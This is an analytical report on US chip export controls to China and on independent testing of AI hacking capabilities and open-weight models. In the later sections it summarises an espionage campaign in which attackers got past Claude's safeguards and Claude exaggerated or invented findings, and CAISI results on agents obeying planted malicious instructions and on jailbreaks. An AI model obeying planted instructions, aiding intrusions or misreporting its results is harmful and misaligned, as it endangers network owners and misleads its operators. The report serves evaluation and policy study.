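| January 2025 | Biden's Commerce Department issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with quotas for many countries |
| April 2025 | Trump's Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under the limits |
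| May 2025 | Commerce says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 after all |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent for the government |
| May 2026 | Commerce says Chinese-owned firms abroad still need licences |
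| November 2026 | Commerce requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to put three stricter chip bills into the annual defence bill |

Four questions help to compare each step with the threat:

1. Does the measure cover the route by which the harm would come?
2. Does the government keep it up when it costs money?
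3. Would it look the same if only money mattered?
4. Would a milder measure do the job?

A "yes" to the third question proves little, because a sincere security measure can also be profitable, but a "no" is more useful because it means somebody gave up money for some other goal.

### The 2022 controls

The original controls cover some routes to harm much better than others. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Ukrainian military runs AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on boards roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Somebody in China has assembled a dataset for training software to pick out the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. Such software needs none of the restricted chips. The controls therefore do little about cheap weapons that find their own targets, which may be the most likely military use of AI. They address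 the fears about hacking and pace better, because the most capable general models need a lot of computing power.

The US government kept the controls for years while Nvidia lost sales, and added products and countries in 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A government interested only in money would have let Nvidia sell. The controls were probably not a favour to American AI labs either, since they were issued several weeks before ChatGPT was released, when the labs had little political influence.

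The US government could have taken the milder step of letting Chinese companies rent chips in data centres run by Americans, who can monitor customers and cut off their access. For four years it left renting mostly unrestricted but did not require monitoring.

### The H20 ban and the magnets

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20 and called the gap in the controls a "loophole" (Export Compliance Daily, *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*, 2025). The H20 was slow at training models but good at running them. Commerce restricted it the next month, and Huang complained that the resulting write-off was "as big as many semiconductor companies" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*).

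The ban on the H20 chip lasted three months. The chip had not changed by July, but China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare-earth magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal to resume magnet shipments, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip.

So the ban fails the second question, though not quite in the way Nvidia's critics suggest. Weapons need magnets, and a government that gives up one security interest for a more urgent one may be sincere. But the trade limits how dangerous officials can have thought the H20 was. It also showed Beijing that Washington would bargain over the controls.

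### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling China the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, and the government issued the licences. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had talked him down.

Critics said this proved that security was for sale. The government requires a licence because a chip might help China's army or hackers, and a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make the chip less useful to them. Either the government took money to allow the sale of a chip that was too dangerous to export, or the chip was safe and the government had no security reason to hold it back until it was paid. Lawyers added that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and that the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

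Defenders reply that danger comes in degrees. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Huawei was already selling Chinese companies something similar, so a ban would mostly have helped Huawei. Licensing also lets Washington see who is buying and stop sales later. On this view, the government accepted a small risk and made the sellers share the gains with the public, much as governments permit alcohol and tax it.

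The comparison with alcohol works up to a point. A tax can discourage a harmful sale and pay for some of the damage, and it should be higher on more dangerous goods, as the later rate for the H200 was. But an official setting such a tax would begin with an estimate of the harm, whereas by Trump's account this one came out of haggling. Money also does little to make up for a lost military advantage.

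The order of events counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument. The government promised the licences in July, and its officials gave the magnets as the reason. It obtained the 15 per cent a month later, as a charge on a policy it had already changed.

The sale and the charge are easier to judge separately. Selling a dated chip under licence is a defensible compromise, and milder than a ban. The charge does not block any route to harm, so the licence would have protected Americans just as well without it, and a government interested only in money would have imposed it too.

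The deal raised very little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. This is some evidence for Huang's claim that American chips hold back Chinese ones, since Beijing evidently believed it too. It also suggests that the United States cannot keep China dependent by offering chips that Beijing tells its companies to refuse.

### The terms for the H200

Huang met Republican senators in December 2025 to lobby on chip sales to China. He said he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to Fortune (2025). Days later, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 on the government's measure of performance.

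The same day, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme to export H100 and H200 chips. The US attorney in the case called such chips integral to modern military applications. Nobody explained how that description fit with Washington's treatment of the chips as a routine export.

The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Under it, Commerce reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* covers the conditions, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* covers the tariff. The rule itself is in the Federal Register.

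| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Sales to China do not use up supply that Americans need | Shortages for American buyers |
| Exported computing power stays below half of what American customers receive | Chinese purchases catching up with American ones |
| No military, intelligence or weapons users | Military use |
| Buyers screen remote users, and applicants list those from China and seven other places | Renting to banned users |
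| An independent lab tests every shipment before it leaves the United States | Sending a better chip than the licence covers |
| A 25 per cent tariff | Nothing; it raises money |

The government collects its share through the tariff on imported chips, which exempted nearly every American use. The chips are made mainly in Taiwan, so the testing condition brings them into the United States, where the tariff applies. The government may do it this way because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

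Most of the conditions address a real concern, and a government that wanted only revenue would not have capped the volume or kept withholding Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The terms also closely match Huang's formula that Americans should get the best chips, the most chips, and get them first. That doesn't discredit the terms, but they protect American customers more reliably than they prevent military use. Preventing military use depends largely on assurances from Chinese buyers, and American inspectors cannot freely enter data centres in China to check them.

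Gupta and Reddie blame the reversal on Washington's failure to specify which uses of AI it was trying to prevent, which led it to control computing power as a stand-in. Once the debate was about chips and data centres, the firms that own and sell them could turn it into a negotiation over competitiveness without anyone having to show that the danger had shrunk. They make the same point about the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department abandoned, citing the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy, without discussing the dangers that had prompted it.

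### Chips that never enter China

Chinese companies can train models on chips they don't own. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

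For four years the controls left a large route open, and at one point the government widened it. When Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it gave the impression that Chinese-owned companies abroad could buy chips without a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes guidance issued a year later that closed this opening but let data centres keep the chips they had. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that the licence requirement had been in force since November 2023.

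The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with renting directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Chips need a licence if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H200s.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer between buildings.
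- Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt, and the exporter only has to report the sale.

This step matches the pace argument better than any other so far. Commercial interests may have played a part in the exemption, though. American owners are easier to hold to account, which is a security reason to trust them, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian ones. Requiring everyone to report, with licences only for buyers who look suspicious, would be milder and would treat American and Malaysian companies alike.

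BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issues these rules, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen. This suggests disagreement within the government about how strict to be. The rule also appeared during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, when Congress was demanding action, so its timing is weak evidence of when officials recognised the problem. The House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill on remote access at the start of the year.

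### The bills

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Lawmakers are also pursuing rules on tracking chips, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

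A president can give up export regulations in exchange for magnets, but cannot do the same with a ban written into law. Tracking chips is a milder measure that addresses smuggling, costs little, and would let the government relax other limits with more confidence. It does nothing about rented chips, because their location is already known.

Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies have lobbied to strip or soften these provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia of putting profit above security, but she also had a political stake as a leading opponent of the president whose chip sales she was attacking. Congress gives up nothing now with the 18-month ban, so its sincerity will be easier to judge if China offers something valuable for lifting the ban.

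### Lobsters, baby bumps and "tall tales"

Part of this dispute was about facts that people could check later. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* called chip smuggling a major threat, cited cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and said that smugglers had hidden processors in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics".

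Smugglers did hide chips among live lobsters, as Anthropic said. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traced the anecdotes to a 2022 story on the hardware site Wccftech. But Wccftech's *NVIDIA's chips have been smuggled to China through live lobsters* said such incidents mostly involved parts for consumer PCs, so Anthropic had illustrated a serious claim with examples that did not fit it. Nvidia's spokesperson mocked the examples and did not address the claim that smuggling involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

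Huang went further on 17 May 2025 and said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He pointed out that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. That is a good argument about one product, but smugglers can also move single chips and small servers.

| Statement in 2025 | What came out later |
|---|---|
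| Anthropic: smuggling is large and organised | The Texas defendants admitted a scheme involving at least $160 million of chips, which ran until May 2025. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling |
| Anthropic: smugglers use baby bumps and lobsters | True, mostly of consumer parts |
| Huang: there is no evidence of diversion | The Texas scheme was under way as he spoke |
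| Huang: Blackwell systems are easy to keep track of | Reporters found corporate filings, some of them from before 2026, that place 28 servers with Blackwell chips at companies in China. They published the finding in December 2026 |

Grunewald reports the Super Micro case, in which a Bangkok firm allegedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of power, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. Any supplier that wanted to know where its products were going could have done this kind of calculation.

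On 1 December 2026 Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. The Republican-led committee said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, and that he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. Its senior Democrat said Huang had agreed under oath that some chips had been diverted. *Jensen Huang's Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026) gives both accounts. It also describes a *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 400 servers at Chinese companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive, but could not establish when the servers had arrived.

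Both accounts come from politicians, but the concession they both report went against Huang's interests, so it is credible. His 2025 statement was always weak evidence, because a seller who doesn't look for diversion won't find any. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

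The case against Megaspeed is much less certain. Nvidia's audit initially failed to find about 50,000 of its chips, but Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

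Huang called the controls a failure in 2025, and Chinese companies' models are his best evidence. Gupta and Reddie note that DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large matched the state of the art after training on chips that complied with the rules. But Nvidia had designed DeepSeek's chips to fit under the 2022 limits, and Commerce banned them a year later. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the first limits were too loose, but it is weaker evidence that chips don't matter.

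The effect of the controls depends on how Chinese developers would have done with as many chips as they wanted, which nobody can observe. A narrow gap between American and Chinese models could mean that the controls did nothing or that they stopped China from taking the lead. American companies also accuse Chinese labs of copying their models, which would let a lab make up for some of its missing chips.

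Indirect evidence suggests that the chip shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. Smugglers would not run billion-dollar schemes if Huawei's chips were as good as American ones. Introl, which installs data-centre equipment, says the controls have widened the American lead in computing power.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This supports Huang's view that the controls leak badly. It also supports the case for controls, because it implies that Chinese developers would have had little more than half as much computing power if the controls had covered every route, unless Chinese factories had filled the gap.

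Gupta and Reddie would replace fixed chip limits with continuous tests of what AI systems can do. A chip maker seeking an export licence would lend its hardware to independent evaluators, who would measure whether it speeds up dangerous work such as finding software flaws. If a cluster of ordinary chips proved sufficient for such work, Commerce would have to revise its limits. Testing would make the controls harder to bargain away, because an official who wanted to loosen them would have to dispute a test result. The tests would help less with the fear about pace, which concerns China's total computing power.

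The renting rule will soon provide better evidence about the pace of Chinese labs' progress. Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. If the government refuses most of them and Chinese labs keep improving at the same speed, computing power was less of a constraint than supporters of the controls believe. If it grants most of them, the rule will have added paperwork but changed little else.

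## Measuring the danger independently: cyber capabilities and open-weight models

Gupta and Reddie want export limits to follow from tests of what AI systems can do, which helps only if somebody other than the developer can run the tests. Outsiders can now do much of this work for hacking, the danger that companies and governments cite most often. A proper check of a claim that a model is dangerous goes like this:

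1. State the capability precisely enough that a model could fail. "Good at hacking" is too vague, but "can take over a small company's network without human help" will do.
2. Choose a baseline, meaning what the same attacker could manage with older models, ordinary tools or their own skill.
3. Test under stated conditions, including the number of attempts, the computing budget, whether the model's safeguards are on and whether anyone is defending the network.
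4. Let other people repeat the test, ideally including some who would gain from a different result.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual precedent for a company calling its own model too dangerous to publish. OpenAI feared that people would use the model's fluent text for disinformation and spam. It published a small version in February and larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied the effects. In one survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public, so releasing the full model would add very little. Two recent computer science graduates had also built a copy of the full model for about $50,000 of computing, so there was little point in holding it back.

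The feared harms came later, with stronger models, and were smaller than predicted. In 2024 OpenAI reported that several covert influence campaigns had used its products, but thought they had gained little audience by doing so. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the episode and concludes that society has adjusted to the faults of language models. It says that Anthropic's caution in 2026 may be justified, but that it too has "elements of a publicity stunt".

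The episode is a poor guide to whether later warnings are wrong, because nobody in 2019 had a good way to measure how much harm convincing text does. It is easier to tell whether a model has broken into a computer.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing it gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair the flaws before attackers had models as good.

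Sceptics asked why a company that wanted to protect software had built a website that looked like a product launch, when it could have arranged access quietly. Anthropic gave participants up to $100 million of free usage and announced that they would afterwards pay several times the price of its best public model. The announcement also argued that America and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a position that benefits Anthropic. But the company gave up the income from selling its strongest model to everyone. The programmer Simon Willison acknowledged the publicity value of calling a model too dangerous to release, but thought the restriction necessary. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Cisco's security chief as saying that AI had "crossed a threshold", but Cisco was a Glasswing partner and sells security products.

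Anthropic did make part of its claim checkable. It described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents it has not yet released. Once it releases the documents, anyone can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the text has not changed. The hashes prevent Anthropic from making up findings afterwards, but they do not show how serious the thousands of other flaws are.

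Anthropic also supplied a baseline. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. This is the right kind of comparison, but Anthropic tested both models itself.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Mythos. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI's job was to test the capability, not judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it already had baselines that Anthropic did not choose.

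AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models solve self-contained hacking puzzles. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In the second, called The Last Ones, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6.

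Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, a few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in two of ten attempts, which is statistically indistinguishable from three in ten. Low success rates are not very reassuring either, because an attacker can try again. With a 30 per cent chance each time, ten independent attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

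The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies, but could not say whether it would get into well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to finish a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts in May.

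AISI confirmed that Mythos was a real advance, though a narrower one than Anthropic had claimed. AISI has its own interest in finding models dangerous, since dangerous models are the reason it exists, but it has no shares to sell, and it published the limits of its test alongside the results.

### Attempts to match Mythos with cheaper models

Several security companies tested whether Mythos was needed. In the most widely cited test, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted the flaw in Anthropic's most prominent example, but only one completely worked out a subtler example. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that small open models could reproduce most of the analyses.

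Finding a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than working out which piece to examine. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models received detailed hints, including where to look. Fort himself had said that his experiments did not show the models could find and exploit the flaws unaided. In the essay's comments, he argued that his company's record of new discoveries matches and sometimes beats that of Mythos.

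A reader then gave one of Fort's models the repaired version of the code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort reran the test on six models and published the result. One recognised the repair every time, two did so some of the time, and three never did. If a model reports a flaw whether or not there is one, its report is not evidence of a flaw. The eight-out-of-eight detection result was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked. Fort deserves credit for publishing this, since his company, AISLE, runs a rival system and he concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model.

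In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, describes a harder test that gave five publicly available models eight tries each at an entire file. None gave a completely correct answer on the subtler flaw. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reports more success with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on cases already fixed in public, though doing it reliably remained hard. These results suggest that Anthropic overstated how much of the work depended on Mythos. They don't contradict AISI's results, because AISI tested carrying out a long attack, where the gap was widest.

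### Repairs and a broken signature scheme

Software maintainers are useful witnesses because they have to decide whether a reported flaw is real before they fix it. Their experience with Mythos varied. The model found one vulnerability in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Mozilla said that one version of Firefox included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos. According to the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a list of reports on the model, Mozilla dealt with more Firefox security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

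Other AI tools had already examined curl, and AISLE alone had found five vulnerabilities there, so curl was an unusually hard test. But by October, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, was announcing fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in one release. Some of those were probably in the code when Mythos examined it. Results from this one project are therefore weak evidence for or against Mythos's capabilities.

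Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners have found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners compete with Anthropic in AI and could dispute the total, but outsiders can't check it until the fixes are public.

Cryptography gave a cleaner result, which other cryptographers can check for themselves. In July Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness, which makes the human baseline hard to dispute. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. HAWK's designers, who had good reason to defend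 it, withdrew it the next day. Since nobody had deployed HAWK, the finding shows capability but put no one at risk.

### The espionage report

Tests measure what a model can do in a laboratory, but evidence of how attackers use it usually comes from its developer. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the Chinese hacking campaign against about thirty targets. China denied involvement. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta publishes open-weight models, so he had a stake too.

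Anthropic admitted, against its own interests, that spies had got past its safeguards, that only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Those admissions make it credible that the campaign happened. The percentage is much less certain. Only Anthropic has the logs, and it corrected its first version, which greatly overstated how quickly Claude made requests. It also gave no baseline, although attackers have automated parts of their work for decades. Later surveys such as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* repeat the figure, but they take it from the same report.

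### Marginal risk

Anthropic could restrict Mythos because it kept the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that option on release. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the developer also loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. People can remove the safeguards that remain. AISI also lists benefits. Users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them and rely on them staying the same, and some safety research needs access to the weights.

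Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the right question is how much danger openness adds beyond what already exists, which they called marginal risk. They proposed six steps for estimating it. The last column below applies those steps to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, using figures from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's testing body.

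| Step | What the analyst does | Kimi K3 and hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Say who would do what to whom | Criminals break into company networks |
| Existing risk | Estimate the harm without the open model | Criminals already do this with human skill, ordinary tools and other AI models |
| Existing defences | Ask what already limits the harm | Updates, access controls and monitoring, which small organisations often lack |
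| Marginal risk | Show what the open model adds | It went further through the simulated attack than the best earlier open model, but never reached the most serious outcome in 41 exploit tests |
| Ease of defence | Ask whether defenders can adapt | They can use stronger closed models to find flaws first, if they are quick |
| Uncertainty | State the assumptions | Preliminary tests, no defenders in the simulation, and nobody can recall the weights |

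Judged by these steps, Kimi K3 adds some danger for small, badly defended organisations and rather little for well-defended ones. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier research on several kinds of misuse and found that most studies skipped some of them. In their worked examples, they judged the marginal risk of automated hacking low at the time, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

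A US Commerce Department agency used the idea in July 2024 when it advised against immediate restrictions on open weights and recommended monitoring instead. OpenAI also applied it before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, when it retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, then compared them with open models already available.

The most serious criticism is that the baseline moves with each release. If ten releases in a row each raise attackers' success by 10%, each looks minor compared with the last, but together they multiply attackers' success by about 2.6. An analyst can correct for this by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2024. The result also depends on which existing models count. Moonshot said in October that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber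 capability". If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could meet that standard while releasing an open model as capable as any closed one, including one that a lab would let only vetted companies use.

### How far behind the open models are

The Last Ones allows a comparison between open and closed models.

| Model | Type | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Completed attacks in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
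| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open, Chinese | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open, Chinese | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models | Closed | by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier. On a wider set of tests, AISI put the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates the gap at four to eight months, using other people's data. Several methods therefore indicate that defenders get a head start of some months, and that it has shrunk. The open models were also much cheaper. At list prices, one full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although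 DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far.

The two institutes turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the correct way to measure capability, but it understates how important the open models are to criminals, who cannot get an American model without safeguards. Their choice is between Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and a public American model that refuses many requests and whose maker can close their accounts.

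### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, mixed security findings with commercial ones. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI.) Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it proved "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings support different parts of that statement:

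- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. That is a security problem for anyone who uses them.
- The same model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the American models. The figure matters less than it seems to, since anyone running the weights can remove the safeguards anyway.
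- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which matters to their users and to governments worried about propaganda.
- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks, and an American model of similar quality to DeepSeek's cost 35 per cent less to use. Those are selling points. Weakness at hacking makes DeepSeek's model less of a danger to everyone else.
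- Downloads had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. A vulnerable model in wide use exposes more people, and it also costs American companies customers.

CAISI's later reports rely more on measurement. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and found the values that best fit all the results. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

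DeepSeek's report had placed the model level with American ones about two months old. CAISI put it eight months behind, because it did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen to report. That is a good reason not to rely on developers' scores, Chinese or American. The eight months is an average over five subjects, and security depends mostly on one of them, hacking. The model was close to the leaders in mathematics and science, but it solved only 32 per cent of the hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent, and a small, cheap American model that anyone could use did as well as DeepSeek's.

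By that evidence, V4 Pro was a bigger threat to American companies' sales than to the security of American networks. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of betting on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. A government might reasonably act on this serious economic problem, but it would need a justification separate from security.

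CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, so its findings in favor of Chinese models are its most credible. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. CAISI (2025) called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, though The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put GLM-5.2 far behind the leading models on safety.

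### Copying

American labs say Chinese rivals copied their models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

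DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that text it collected from the web contained some. That is plausible, so a Chinese model's resemblance to ChatGPT is weak evidence of deliberate copying. The account records are much better evidence, but the accusing companies hold them. Critics point out that American labs trained on books and websites without asking permission. That weakens the complaint that copying is unfair, but doesn't affect whether it is dangerous.

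Copying costs the labs money because they pay for research and a rival sells the result for less. It harms security to the extent that it puts dangerous abilities into models without safeguards sooner. The marginal harm is therefore how many months sooner this happens, and nobody has measured that.

Chinese models trail the leaders by more in hacking than in other subjects, which hints that copying does not pass on every skill equally. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may itself explain the gap, possibly because a copier can learn only from answers the original model gives, and American models refuse many hacking requests. If so, copying transfers commercially valuable skills more effectively than dangerous ones, and the lost sales would be real but the security harm smaller than the labs imply. The evidence for this is thin, though,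 and the gap may be closing. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports a November test by the evaluation company Vals in which DeepSeek came just behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to selected users.

The House committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which later cost billions to remove. Dependence on a supplier is a real concern, but anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and its maker cannot switch it off. Hidden behaviour is a closer parallel, and the committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Testers can sometimes find such differences. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that one DeepSeek model wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent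 of the time, and 27 per cent when the request mentioned Tibet.

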